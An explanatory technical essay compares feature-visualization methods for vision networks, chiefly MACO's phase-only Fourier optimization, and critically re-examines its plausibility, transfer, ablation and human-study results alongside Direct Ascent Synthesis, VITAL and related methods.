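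$$a(x)=\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{u,v}r\,|G|\cos(\varphi-\psi).$$

The response is highest when $\varphi=\psi$ for every wave, so that each wave's crests line up with the unit's weights. The gradient with respect to the phase is then zero, and the wave stops changing. Under the Fourier parametrization, the same wave would keep growing as long as the gradient pointed in the same direction.

MACO limits the strength of fine waves but does not slow down their phases. Under plain gradient ascent, these phases would change slowly because the gradient for each phase contains the factor $r$, which is small for fine waves. NAdam largely cancels this factor by rescaling each step. With a learning rate of 1.0, a phase moves by roughly one radian per step while its gradient keeps the same sign, so both fine and coarse waves can shift by half a cycle in three or four steps.

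The search also produces a transparency mask with almost no extra computation. To compute the gradient for the phases, the program first has to compute the gradient for the pixels. It averages these pixel gradients over all the steps and makes the pixels with small averages transparent. The mask is useful because MACO can't remove waves that don't affect the unit, so they stay in the image at their natural strength, with arbitrary phases.

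MACO's settings vary in practice. Fel and several of his co-authors maintain Xplique, a library of explanation methods. According to Xplique's *Modern Feature Visualization (MaCo)*, it uses 32 crops per step by default, and their average size shrinks from 50 to 5 percent of the image during the search. Serre Lab's *Horama*, a PyTorch version from the same group, takes 1,000 steps with six crops of 20 to 25 percent. MACO removes some of the settings that earlier methods needed, but users still have to choose the crops and the noise.

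### What phase carries and what it leaves out

Fel and colleagues leave the phase free because people recognize objects mainly by phase. Oppenheim and Lim reviewed the classic demonstrations of this in 1981, and later experiments mostly agree. *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes* combined the phases of photographs with random magnitudes, and the resulting images largely kept the edges of the originals. *Implicit Associations With Nature and Urban Environments* used images that keep the magnitudes of a photograph but scramble its phases, because they resemble the original in contrast, colour and mix of frequencies while people have trouble recognizing any objects in them.

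Phase-scrambled photographs also show that natural magnitudes alone do not make an image legible. A MACO search starts with an image like this, so all the recognizable content has to come from the phases that the search finds.

The evidence on human vision is more mixed than the argument for MACO suggests. One of the papers that Fel and colleagues cite in support, from 2004, calls rapid scene categorization "an amplitude-based process" in its title. *The role of low-level image features in the affective categorization* comes closer to their view. A simple classifier trained only on the magnitudes of emotionally charged and neutral photographs told pairs of categories apart 70 to 75 percent of the time, but people who saw the scenes briefly got very little from the magnitudes alone.

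A network might use such differences in magnitude even if people don't. MACO can't show this, because it gives every class the same magnitudes. The loss is probably greatest for regular textures. *Different symmetries, different mechanisms* swapped the magnitudes and phases of symmetric and random patterns. For most patterns the phase carried the structure, but when a motif repeated many times, the structure became easier to see in the magnitudes. The image that most activates a wire mesh detector would have a few very strong waves at the spacing of the mesh, and MACO does not allow any wave to be stronger than average.

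MACO also limits artifacts of the architecture. The checkerboards that strided convolutions leave in the gradient and the 16-pixel grid of a ViT's patches both concentrate their energy in a few frequencies, and MACO fixes those frequencies at the magnitude they have in natural images. If MACO produces clean images, the improvement could therefore come from weaker non-robust features or from weaker grid patterns.

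### The linear unit with fixed magnitudes

The linear unit with one strong coordinate of weight 1 and 10,000 weak ones of weight 0.05 shows how much fixing the magnitude changes the search. Suppose the strong coordinate must have magnitude 1 and each weak one 0.01. The norm of the image is $\sqrt{1+10{,}000\times0.01^2}=\sqrt2$, the same as before, but the search can choose only the sign of each coordinate.

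In this example, the sign acts as the phase. Shifting a wave by half a cycle swaps its crests and troughs, which is the same as multiplying it by −1. *Amplitude-Phase Recombination* (2021) similarly treats each Fourier coefficient of a real image as a set of contrasts between parts of the image, with the phase encoding the signs of those contrasts.

All the weights are positive, so the best choice is a plus sign everywhere:

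$$a(x^\star)=1+0.05\times10{,}000\times0.01=6.$$

| | Free magnitudes | Fixed magnitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong coordinate | 0.277 | 1 |
| Each weak coordinate | 0.014 | 0.01 |
| Weak coordinates' share of the energy | 96% | 50% |
| Activation | 7.21 | 6 |
| Weak coordinates' share of the activation | 96% | 83% |

The picture changes far more than the activation does. The outline of the head, which the strong coordinate represents, is now 3.6 times as strong and has as much energy as all the fine patterns together, so a person would probably see it. But the fine patterns still supply five sixths of the activation. If their signs were random, their contributions would nearly cancel, typically adding up to about 0.05 in either direction. Choosing the signs raises their sum to 5 without making any pattern stronger.

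MACO works in almost the same way as an $\ell_\infty$ attack. The attack changes every pixel value by a fixed amount and chooses only the direction. MACO fixes the strength of each Fourier component at its average in photographs and chooses only the phase. Fixing the magnitude therefore keeps non-robust features from dominating the image, but does not remove them.

This also weakens the link between legibility and activation. In the example, a researcher would see a head and might conclude that the unit responds mainly to heads, although an image with only the outline would reach an activation of 1. To check this on a real network, one could scramble the phases above some frequency in a finished MACO image and measure how far the activation falls. A large drop would mean that fine patterns at natural strength produce much of the activation.

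### Closeness to photographs

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier parametrization and with ordinary pixel optimization on a ViT, a ResNetV2 and a FlexiViT. For each network and method, they made 500 images, each maximizing the logit of a different ImageNet class. The two older methods used the ten augmentations from Lucid, a library for feature visualization.

"Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization" introduced a plausibility score, which measures how far an optimized image is from photographs of its class. The score is the distance between the image's activations in a network's intermediate layers and those of the closest photograph in the class. The FID compares the mean and covariance of Inception's activations on whole sets of images. Lower is better for both metrics.

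| Score | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | MACO | 1473 | 1097 | 1248 |
| | Fourier parametrization | 1815 | 1817 | 1837 |
| | Pixels | 1866 | 1920 | 1933 |
| FID | MACO | 230.68 | 241.68 | 312.66 |
| | Fourier parametrization | 250.25 | 257.81 | 318.15 |
| | Pixels | 247.12 | 268.59 | 346.41 |

MACO had the best score in every column, but its lead varied by measure. Its plausibility distance was 40 percent lower than the Fourier parametrization's on the ViT and 32 percent lower on ResNetV2, while its FID was only 6 percent lower on the ViT and 2 percent lower on ResNetV2. The FID values are rough estimates because Inception's last layer has at least 1,000 entries, and 500 images are too few to estimate a covariance matrix of that size accurately.

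Both scores reward closeness to photographs, and MACO forces its images to match photographs in Fourier magnitude. A better score therefore results partly from this constraint and is weak evidence that the image explains the unit. Fel and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They write that an informative image may have to depart from the natural-image spectrum, for instance to reveal a spurious feature that the model relies on, and would then score worse.

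The scores also cover only class logits. Fel and colleagues show MACO images for channels inside FlexiViT and the ViT, but report no measurements for them. They remark that the images for logits become more abstract as the model becomes more complex, so the constraint does not make a ViT's images as good as a smaller network's.

### Transfer to other networks

To test whether other networks would classify the images as intended, Fel and colleagues ran six classifiers on them that were not used in the optimization. The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier assigned to the intended class, first for MACO and then for the Fourier parametrization.

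| Classifier | Images from FlexiViT | Images from ViT | Images from ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68 / 38 | 48 / 37 | 93 / 36 |
| VGG16 | 64 / 30 | 50 / 30 | 90 / 20 |
| Xception | 85 / 61 | 73 / 62 | 97 / 64 |
| EfficientNet | 88 / 25 | 63 / 25 | 82 / 21 |
| ConvNeXt | 96 / 52 | 84 / 55 | 93 / 60 |
| DenseNet | 84 / 32 | 66 / 31 | 93 / 25 |

Fel and colleagues describe Fourier images of a ViT as impossible for people to interpret, but in this table other networks still classified 25 to 62 percent of them correctly. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1 percent of the time. The hypothesis about non-robust features predicts this result, since separately trained networks should learn some of the same hidden patterns.

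The ViT's patch embedding and random starting weights do not explain these results well. All six classifiers are convolutional, so they do not share the patch embedding, and a grid pattern that looks the same for every class could not help them distinguish the classes. Sensitivity left over from the ViT's starting weights should not carry over to a VGG16 either. Each image must therefore contain some information about its class that comes from the training data.

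It is less certain that people cannot see this information. A Fourier image of a ladybug might contain red patches with black spots, as Zhu and Cangelosi later found for ViT-B/16, and a classifier could use the colours even if a person saw only a mess. Fel and colleagues did not ask people to name the classes and did not test images with the same magnitudes but scrambled phases. The optimization also included ten augmentations, which tend to remove the most fragile patterns, so the features that transferred may be fairly robust.

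The MACO images also suggest this. They transferred better than the Fourier-parametrized images in all 18 comparisons, averaging 64 percent against 40 percent for the ViT. If strong high frequencies were the main feature the networks shared, limiting them should have reduced the transfer. Either the shared features lie mostly at lower frequencies, or fine patterns transfer just as well at natural strength, which is consistent with the linear example.

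Fourier images transferred about equally well whichever network they came from. Their averages over the six classifiers were 40 percent for both FlexiViT and the ViT and 38 percent for ResNetV2. All six classifiers are convolutional, like ResNetV2, so we might have expected its images to do better. With MACO they did much better, at 91 percent. The Fourier images of all three networks may contain a similar, limited amount of shared content, with the rest being noise peculiar to each network. But the two methods also use different augmentations, so we cannot tell from the table how much of the improvement comes from the magnitudes.

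### The ablation

Fel and colleagues then removed the parts of MACO one after another on FlexiViT. Within each method, the removals in the rows below are cumulative. Even the complete methods have different plausibility scores and FIDs here than in the main comparison, so these scores are comparable only with each other.

| Method | Plausibility | FID | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 571.68 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
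| without transparency mask | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| also without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| also without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier parametrization | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| without augmentations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Removing the mask barely changes the FID or the logit. Also removing the crops and the noise more than doubles the logit, from about 5 to 11.7, and worsens the FID from 208.1 to 324.5. This leaves only the magnitude constraint, and the FID is then worse than the 312.5 of the Fourier parametrization without augmentations. MACO still has a slightly better plausibility score, at 707.3 against 735.9.

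The magnitude constraint alone therefore does not explain MACO's better images. An image with the magnitudes of an average photograph can still be about as far from real photographs as one whose magnitudes were optimized freely. Nobody scored the legibility of the images made without crops and noise, so they might be somewhat easier to read than their FID suggests. But excess high-frequency energy can't be the whole problem, because these images don't have it.

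The logits fit the linear example quite well. Without augmentations, fixing the magnitudes lowered the logit from 12.4 to 11.7, or about 6 percent, while the linear unit lost 17 percent. Optimizing only the phases can evidently activate this network almost as strongly as optimizing both phases and magnitudes. The comparison is rough, since the two searches need not produce images with the same total energy.

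Augmentation reduced activation much more, cutting the logit by more than half under MACO and by three quarters under the Fourier parametrization. The results therefore support the prediction that making an image legible lowers its activation, but most of the reduction comes from requiring the image to activate the logit even when cropped and noised. Much of the original response came from patterns that a small change can disrupt. We would expect this if the patterns were non-robust features, and equally if they exploited quirks of one network.

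The linear example cannot explain why augmentation helps MACO so much. If crops and noise only weakened the unit's response to each fine pattern, the best signs would stay the same, and so would the image, because its magnitudes are fixed. So the augmentations must change which phases work best.

Random crops may push the search from phases that suit one position towards phases that form contours, which are also what people recognize. Each step's crop places the image at a different position relative to the network's grid. Moving a 512-pixel image sideways by one pixel changes the phase of a wave that repeats once across the image by 0.7 degrees, but it changes the phase of a wave that repeats 256 times by 180 degrees. No fixed phase of a single fine wave is therefore right for long. The waves that make up an edge shift together and stay aligned with one another, so it remains an edge wherever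 it lands.

Cropping may also filter out fine waves directly. The images in the main comparison were 512 pixels wide. If 25 percent refers to the width, an average crop is 128 pixels wide, and the program has to enlarge it to the network's input width of 224 pixels. A wave can repeat at most 64 times across such a crop, compared with 112 times across the network's input. The finest waves would then hardly reach the network during the search, whatever their magnitude. With the default settings in Serre Lab's *Horama*, where crops are 200 to 250 pixels wide on the same reading, this effect would mostly disappear.

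Augmentation improved the FID by about 116 points under MACO and by 53.5 points under the Fourier parametrization, and Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO benefits more. But the methods used different sets of augmentations, two for MACO and ten for the Fourier parametrization, and MACO's crops may be more effective. The complete MACO also reached a higher logit, 5.12 against 3.22, even though the Fourier parametrization can produce every image that MACO can. Either the Fourier search missed better images, or its ten augmentations made its task harder.

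The ablation can't separate the effect of the constraint from that of the crops, because it doesn't include the Fourier parametrization with MACO's augmentations. Serre Lab later gave both methods the same default noise and crops, so this comparison is easy to run. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) ran it on five other networks, including two large ViTs, and MACO did better on most measures, but not all.

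### The human study

Scores from other networks can't establish whether people learn anything from an image, so in September 2023 Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people online and asked them to predict what a network would respond to. They excluded 17 who did significantly worse than chance and analysed the answers of the other 174.

In each trial, a participant saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a square covering a different part. In one copy, the square covered the part where it reduced the unit's activation most. In the other, it covered a different object or a different part of the same object. The participant had to choose the copy that the network would "favour". Three groups also saw four optimized images for the unit on the left of the screen. One group's images came from the Fourier parametrization, another's from MACO with the transparency mask, and the third's from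 MACO without the mask. A control group saw no optimized images.

The units were the logits of 19 classes, such as peacock, broccoli and cowboy boot, in VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT. Each participant saw every class once per network, for a total of 57 trials.

Fel and colleagues used a logistic regression to estimate how each condition changes the log-odds of a correct answer, allowing for differences between participants and between classes. The odds ratios in the table are calculated from the published differences in log-odds.

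| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| MACO without mask, against control | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| MACO with mask, against control | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| MACO without mask, against Fourier | 0.66 | 1.9 |
| MACO with mask, against Fourier | 0.43 | 1.5 |

All four differences are statistically significant. The two MACO groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the mask did not measurably help. The Fourier group did not differ significantly from the control group, but its published estimate is about 0.26 higher, an odds ratio of 1.3, so its images may have helped a little.

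Together with the transfer scores, this result gives some support for hidden features, because other networks recognized the class in a sizeable share of the Fourier images, while people gained little or nothing from seeing them. But the two tests differ too much to settle the question, since the classifiers had to name a class and the participants had to judge the effect of a covered patch in a photograph.

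People did worst on the ViT. The log-odds of a correct answer were 0.49 higher for ResNet50 and 0.35 higher for VGG16 than for the ViT. Fel and colleagues take this to mean that the ViT was the hardest network to interpret. However, the estimate pools all four groups, including the people who saw no optimized images. The ViT's trials may have been harder because its responses to covered photographs are harder to guess, regardless of the quality of its optimized images.

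The study also does not show that MACO helps with ViTs in particular. Testing that requires an interaction term in the regression, which lets each method's benefit vary between networks. Fel and colleagues compared models with and without this term by the Akaike information criterion, which weighs fit against the number of parameters. The scores were nearly equal, at 11,482 and 11,481, and they chose the simpler model, which assumes that MACO improves the log-odds equally on all three networks. Their conclusion that MACO helps people understand deeper models where the Fourier parametrization does not is therefore stronger than the analysis supports. The data show a benefit averaged over an old convolutional network, a deeper one and a ViT.

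How much the images can help also depends on the choice of photographs and covered patches. In a pilot with 42 people, Fel and colleagues followed earlier researchers in putting the second square where it left the activation highest. The square often landed on the background, and the control group chose correctly 83 percent of the time without any optimized images, so they changed the procedure. Görgün and colleagues later used a similar task on ResNet50 with 42 participants, who were right 92.86 percent of the time with MACO and 90.48 percent with the Fourier parametrization for class logits, which match 39 and 38 correct answers out of 42. Without a control group, it is hard to know how many of these answers depended on the optimized images.

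## Other constraints on the image, tested on unchanged models

When Fel and colleagues removed the crops and noise from MACO and kept only the fixed magnitudes, the images were still about as far from photographs as those with free magnitudes. A natural spectrum may therefore not be enough to make an image legible, and it may not be necessary either. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 help test both possibilities by constraining the image in other ways while leaving the model unchanged.

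### Images built from many sizes

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, write an image as a sum of smaller images enlarged to full size:

$$x=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_{r}\mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big).$$

Each component $P_r$ is a colour image of $r$ by $r$ pixels, with sizes from 1 by 1 (a single colour) to 224 by 224. The tanh function keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. The search adjusts all the components together to raise the cosine similarity between the image's CLIP embedding and the embedding of a caption, such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland".

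Fort and Whitaker used three CLIP models at once, one from OpenAI and two from the OpenCLIP project. All three were ViT-B/32 models, which cut the image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The search took 100 steps of plain gradient ascent at a learning rate of 0.2. Each step combined the gradients from all three models and from 32 altered copies of the image, each shifted by up to 56 pixels in both directions, with added random noise of standard deviation 0.2. Fort and Whitaker optimized an image 336 pixels wide and kept the middle 224 to leave room for the shifts.

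The power spectrum of an image made this way falls with a slope of about −2, as in photographs. Nothing in the method fixes that slope, but the sum of sizes favours it. Suppose resizing simply copies each value of $P_r$ over a block of $(224/r)^2$ pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient for that value is the sum of the gradients over its block, and a step adds the whole sum to every pixel in the block. A pattern that barely varies within a block therefore grows $(224/r)^2$ times as fast through $P_r$ as it would through separate pixels. A wave that repeats $f$ times across the image needs at least $2f$ pixels per row, so only components with $r\ge 2f$ can carry it. With one component for every whole-number size, as the paper's notation suggests, the growth rate of the wave is proportional to

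$$\sum_{r=2f}^{224}\Big(\frac{224}{r}\Big)^2\approx\frac{224^2}{2f}$$

for waves much coarser than the finest. If the gradient were equally strong at every frequency, the amplitudes would follow $1/f$ and the power $1/f^2$.

The Fourier parametrization with Adam favours low frequencies to about the same degree, yet it failed on the ViT that Fel and colleagues tested. So summing images of different sizes is probably not the only reason that Fort and Whitaker's images are readable. They also shifted the image further than the 2017 recipe does, used plain gradient ascent instead of Adam, and optimized towards captions instead of class logits. They did not test which of these differences matters.

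Fort and Whitaker's ablation consists of three pictures. Optimizing pixels directly gave a typical adversarial pattern. Adding augmentations and the two extra models gave the picture some structure, but it was still incoherent. Adding the sum of sizes as well made it natural and easy to interpret. Fort and Whitaker write that neither the augmentations nor the sum of sizes is enough alone, but they do not show a picture made with the sum of sizes and no augmentations.

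Apart from the spectrum, their evidence is entirely visual. They also used extra captions to make many of the pictures. The score subtracted 0.3 times the similarity to "Optical Character Recognition", because the search otherwise tends to write the target caption in the picture. For one gallery, they also added a caption with terms such as "volumetric lighting" to the score. Some of the visual quality may therefore come from these extra captions.

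Fort and Whitaker found that some CLIP models were particularly bad at producing images, for no obvious reason. The sum of sizes favours low frequencies equally for every model, so these models may have failed despite a roughly natural spectrum. They published no images or spectra for these models, so it is also possible that the models' gradients were strong enough at high frequencies to overcome the constraint. They also say they lack a complete theory of why the method avoids adversarial patterns.

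### Scores from a competing method

In *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026) tested Direct Ascent Synthesis on 10,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They compared it with their own method, with a 2024 method by Kazemi and others that optimizes pixels directly, and with CLIPAG, Ganz and Elad's adversarially fine-tuned CLIP. CLIPSIM is the similarity between the image and its caption, as measured by CLIP.

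| Method | CLIP weights | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score | CLIPSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pixel optimization | Unchanged | 140.1 | 4.8 | 61.4 |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis, one model | Unchanged | 161.8 | 5.7 | 22.7 |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis, three models | Unchanged | 121.6 | 8.36 | 36.9 |
| D'Orazio and colleagues | Unchanged | 72.5 | 9.5 | 38.6 |
| CLIPAG | Fine-tuned | 42.3 | 18.7 | 34.7 |

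Direct pixel optimization had by far the highest similarity to the captions and one of the worst FIDs, as we would expect if the search finds patterns that CLIP responds to but photographs lack. Direct Ascent Synthesis had an even worse FID with one model. Using three models lowered its FID by a quarter, although Fort and Whitaker had called the benefit marginal. Patterns that activate only one model add little to a sum over three, so agreement between models may contribute more to the images than their paper suggests.

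These scores come from researchers with a rival method, and FID measures how close images are to photographs, not how legible they are. The scores still make it harder to credit the sum of sizes alone. CLIPAG's much better FID also fits the earlier evidence that adversarial training, even with a small budget, improves optimized images.

D'Orazio and colleagues impose an order on the frequencies. They store the image in a small neural network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour:

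$$f_\theta(i,j)=(\text{red},\text{green},\text{blue}).$$

The early layers of this network represent low frequencies and the later ones high frequencies. The search changes the network's weights, and its highest learning rate moves gradually from the early layers to the late ones, so broad shapes settle before detail is added. According to the paper's ablations, this schedule suppresses high-frequency artifacts on an unchanged CLIP ViT-B/32.

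The search begins with a blurred photograph whose caption resembles the requested one, and an extra loss term keeps the result's CLIP embedding close to those of similar photographs. Some of the broad shapes may come from the starting photograph, so the search need not build them from noise.

### A numerical test of multiple resolutions

Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann (*Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models*, 2025) tested the sum of sizes more thoroughly, although for a different purpose. They wanted to replace a large collection of labelled photographs with one synthetic image per class, so that a linear classifier trained on a model's activations for these images would work on ordinary photographs.

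At each step, their program draws a random linear classifier $W$ and computes how the synthetic images $X_s$ and a batch of photographs $X_r$ would each change it. The search makes the two changes point in the same direction by minimizing

$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_W L(W\phi(X_s)),\ \nabla_W L(W\phi(X_r))\big),$$

where $\phi$ is the unchanged model. This is not activation maximization, but the gradient still passes through a frozen vision transformer to the pixels, and the same high-frequency patterns appear.

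Cazenavette and colleagues adopted Fort and Whitaker's idea with sizes doubling from 1 to 256 pixels, and added the finer sizes gradually. They also flipped and cropped the images at random and added noise. They used the ViT-B versions of CLIP, DINO-v2, EVA-02 and MoCo-v3, which differ in how they were pretrained. The table gives the average accuracy of the linear classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes, first with the model that produced the images and then with the other three.

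| Version | Same model | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 87.2% | 77.8% |
| Ordinary pixels instead of many sizes | 85.7% | 67.1% |
| No augmentations | 68.6% | 33.3% |

Without the multiple sizes, the images visibly filled with high-frequency patterns and lost their coherence. The drop was only 1.5 percentage points on the model that produced them but 10.7 on the others. The high-frequency patterns therefore did little harm on that model, and much of what they contributed there did not transfer to the others. Non-robust features that all four models share would have transferred better, but each model may have learned different non-robust features because their pretraining differed.

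The pixel images still contained some information shared between models. They gave 67.1 percent on other models, slightly more than the 64.3 percent average for classifiers trained on one randomly chosen photograph per class. As with the Fourier images that Fel and colleagues showed to other networks, it is unclear how much of this information people could see.

The version without augmentations kept the multiple sizes, which favour low frequencies, but its images looked like blobs of colour with only a hint of geometry. Suppressing high-frequency patterns therefore did not produce recognizable objects. Augmentations mattered more than the sum of sizes on every model, as they did in the MACO ablation.

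### Matching the activations of photographs

VITAL, introduced by Görgün and colleagues in 2025, constrains the activations inside the network instead of the frequencies of the image. It looks for an image whose activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of a set of reference photographs, rather than one that maximizes the unit's response. For a class, the references are 50 random photographs of that class, and for an inner unit, they are the pieces of photographs that activate the unit most.

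A channel produces one activation for each position in the image. To compare two such sets of activations, VITAL sorts both and matches the values by rank. Suppose a channel has the activations $(0.2, 0.9, 0.5)$ at three positions, and the sorted activations for a reference photograph are $(0, 0.1, 2.0)$. The highest current activation gets the highest reference value as its target, and so on, which gives the targets $(0, 2.0, 0.1)$. The loss is the mean squared difference:

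$$\tfrac13\big[(0.2-0)^2+(0.9-2.0)^2+(0.5-0.1)^2\big]=0.47.$$

With 50 photographs, the program sorts each photograph's activations and averages them across photographs at each rank. It sums the losses over channels and layers and backpropagates the total to the pixels.

Inner units need a further step, because photographs that activate a unit also contain things that don't affect it. Photographs of birds' beaks often contain grass, for example, so matching all the activations would add grass to the image for a beak unit. VITAL uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a unit's response back through the network and scores each earlier activation by its contribution. VITAL multiplies each activation by its score before matching, so activations that contribute nothing to the unit have almost no effect on the loss.

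### The retest of MACO

Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with MACO and the Fourier parametrization on two large vision transformers, ViT-L-16 and ViT-L-32. They made three images per ImageNet class with each method. They measured how often the network used to produce an image assigned it to the intended class, and how often a separate CLIP model chose the right class name. Their table also includes Plug-In Inversion, a 2022 method that relies on augmentations.

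| Network | Images | Network's own accuracy | CLIP's accuracy | Right class in CLIP's top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-16 | Fourier parametrization | 25.3% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| | MACO | 44.3% | 3.9% | 10.6% |
| | VITAL | 99.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% |
| | Photographs | – | 64.8% | 89.3% |
| ViT-L-32 | Fourier parametrization | 17.0% | 10.3% | 28.1% |
| | MACO | 24.9% | 17.5% | 37.2% |
| | Plug-In Inversion | 100.0% | 38.5% | 67.4% |
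| | VITAL | 89.6% | 56.0% | 85.5% |
| | Photographs | – | 65.8% | 90.0% |

The MACO images mostly failed because they consisted of repeated patterns that were hard to interpret. They had the Fourier magnitudes of an average photograph, so excess high-frequency energy cannot have caused this failure. Non-robust features could still have contributed, since MACO limits them but does not remove them.

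A short calculation shows why a natural spectrum cannot prevent repetition. Let $M(u,v)$ be the Fourier transform of one small motif, such as an eye. If an image contains $K$ copies at independent random positions $(a_k,b_k)$, its expected power at every frequency except zero is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big|\sum_{k=1}^{K}M(u,v)\,e^{-2\pi i(ua_k/W+vb_k/H)}\Big|^2=K\,|M(u,v)|^2.$$

An image of fifty scattered eyes therefore has the same spectrum as an image of one, apart from overall strength. VITAL can distinguish the two images because fifty eyes produce high activations at many more positions in the eye channel than a photograph does.

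Sorting also discards information about position. A face with its eyes in the wrong places can match the photographs' distribution in every channel, at least in layers where each unit responds to only a small part of the image. Görgün and colleagues report such failures, including unrealistic structure in generated images of a Persian cat and a husky. On ViT-L-32, some classes, such as scorpion and water snake, were not clearly visible.

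### Why MACO did worse than in 2023

In the original MACO study by Fel and colleagues, six other networks recognized an average of 64 percent of the images for a ViT, but in the retest CLIP recognized only 3.9 percent of those for ViT-L-16. The two studies used different ViTs, and the original study used classifiers trained on ImageNet's categories, whereas CLIP matches images to class names. The images in the main retest were also 224 pixels wide instead of 512.

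The settings may also explain some of the repetition. Görgün and colleagues followed Fel's advice and used crops of about 25 percent of the image at each step. If this refers to the width, an average crop from a 224-pixel image is 56 pixels wide and is enlarged fourfold for the network. Each crop has to excite the logit alone, so covering the image in small copies of one motif works well. The test uses the whole image, where each copy is a quarter of the size it had during the search. This could be why a ViT often misclassifies images optimized for it.

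Results for inner units also suggest that the search was not working well. On 90 units of a ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues compared the optimized images with the 50 photographs that excited each unit most. The optimized image excited the unit more than the photograph did in only about 26 percent of comparisons for MACO, 31 percent for the Fourier parametrization, and 56 percent for VITAL. A successful search for the strongest response should usually beat photographs, so the MACO and Fourier images in this comparison seem to be far from the maximum.

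CLIP's accuracy is also an imperfect measure of legibility. When Görgün and colleagues made MACO images for ResNet50 at 1,024 pixels instead of 224, they found the larger images easier to read, but CLIP's accuracy fell from 12.9 to 1.6 percent. CLIP takes small inputs, so the program has to shrink the larger images first, which removes much of their detail.

The retest still shows that a natural spectrum does not guarantee a readable image, because some images with natural magnitudes remained unreadable. It is weaker evidence that MACO generally fails on large ViTs, since better crops or a higher resolution might have helped.

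### What people saw

Görgün and colleagues also asked 58 people to judge the images in three tasks. In the first, participants saw a class name and rated from 1 to 5 how well each method's image showed it. In the second, they rated how well images for inner units matched the photographs that activated those units. In both, VITAL received about ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods.

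The third task was harder because participants had to describe an image without any hint. A language model measured how similar each description was to the class name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of MACO or DeepInversion, an older method that also matches statistics of a network's activations. The worst 5 percent of VITAL's images began at a similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the other two methods.

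People found VITAL's images easier to recognize in this study, which the machine scores could not establish. The study covered only about ten examples per task, and its published results do not separate vision transformers from convolutional networks. The methods performed much more similarly in the team's smaller study, which used covered photographs and ResNet50. For inner units, participants were right 95.2 percent of the time with VITAL, 88.9 percent with MACO and 87.3 percent with the Fourier parametrization. An image that is hard to name may therefore still help people predict a unit's behaviour.

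VITAL's main weakness is that it uses photographs of the class. When it makes an image for a class, its loss does not include the logit, so only the reference photographs specify the class. Randomly chosen references gave incoherent images. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs of other classes to the references for ResNet50, CLIP's accuracy in recognizing the generated images fell from 66.6 to 47.3 percent, while ResNet50's own accuracy stayed at 99.9 percent.

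VITAL's success on ViTs shows that these networks retain enough information about a photograph for a search to recover recognizable objects, but not that a search for the strongest response would find those objects. The image inversions of Ilyas and Engstrom are similar in this respect, though they failed on standard ResNets when they started from noise.

### Readable images with free magnitudes

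Plug-In Inversion provides some evidence that recognizable images don't require a fixed natural spectrum. It neither fixes the magnitudes nor uses photographs of the class, yet CLIP recognized 38.5 percent of its images for ViT-L-32, more than twice the percentage for MACO. Görgün and colleagues did not report the spectra of its images, so the spectra may still have been fairly natural.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* describes images that were readable despite visible high-frequency noise. The search maximized similarity to a caption over 1,000 steps of Adam, each using 32 views of the image with random colour changes, shifts and missing patches. This gave interpretable images even on a standard CLIP model, although adversarially fine-tuned models gave better ones with much less noise. The evidence is again visual, but it suggests that an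 image can contain some excess high-frequency energy and remain legible.

The ViT-B/16 images that Zhu and Cangelosi published in August 2025 may be another example. They say that optimizing Fourier coefficients suppresses high-frequency artifacts, but their published algorithm takes plain gradient steps without the weights $w$, which amounts to optimizing pixels. If their program matches that algorithm, the red and black spots in their ladybug image appeared without any preference for low frequencies, so they must be due to the random shifts, rescaling and rotations.

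Zhu and Cangelosi's images for inner units of ViT-B/16 are harder to assess. Channels in the first two layers gave fine dots, lines and stripes that resemble woven fabric, and the patterns became larger and more complex by the fifth layer. They interpret the early patterns as low-level texture detectors. But they did not compare them with photographs or with an untrained ViT, so these could equally be high-frequency patterns that other researchers regard as artifacts. The attacks in the same paper are a reason for caution, because the perturbations for the ViT had a grid pattern that was mostly absent from those for ResNet50V2.

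Zhu and Cangelosi also write that optimization becomes harder as models grow, especially for large ViTs, whose gradients tend to be less informative. They tested only one vision transformer, so this is a conjecture. VITAL produces recognizable objects by following gradients through ViT-L-16 and ViT-L-32, which makes it less likely that gradients in large ViTs contain too little information.

### What each method assumes about images

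Every constraint adds an assumption about images that does not come from the model. The methods differ mainly in how specific this assumption is and whether they need photographs of what they are meant to show.

| Method | Assumption about the image | Photographs used in the search | Evidence on unchanged vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier parametrization (2017) | Low frequencies should grow faster | None | Noisy or repetitive images; low recognition scores |
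| MACO (2023) | Every image has the magnitudes of an average photograph | Average magnitudes of a large collection | Better scores than the Fourier parametrization; repeated patterns in the 2025 retest |
| Zhu and Cangelosi | Content should survive shifts, rescaling and rotation | None | Abstract class motifs, judged by eye |
| Fort and Whitaker | Content should appear at many sizes and survive shifts and noise | None | Coherent pictures; weak FID in a rival's test |
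| Cazenavette and colleagues | As above, with coarse sizes first | Labelled photographs of every class | Classifiers trained on the images work on other models |
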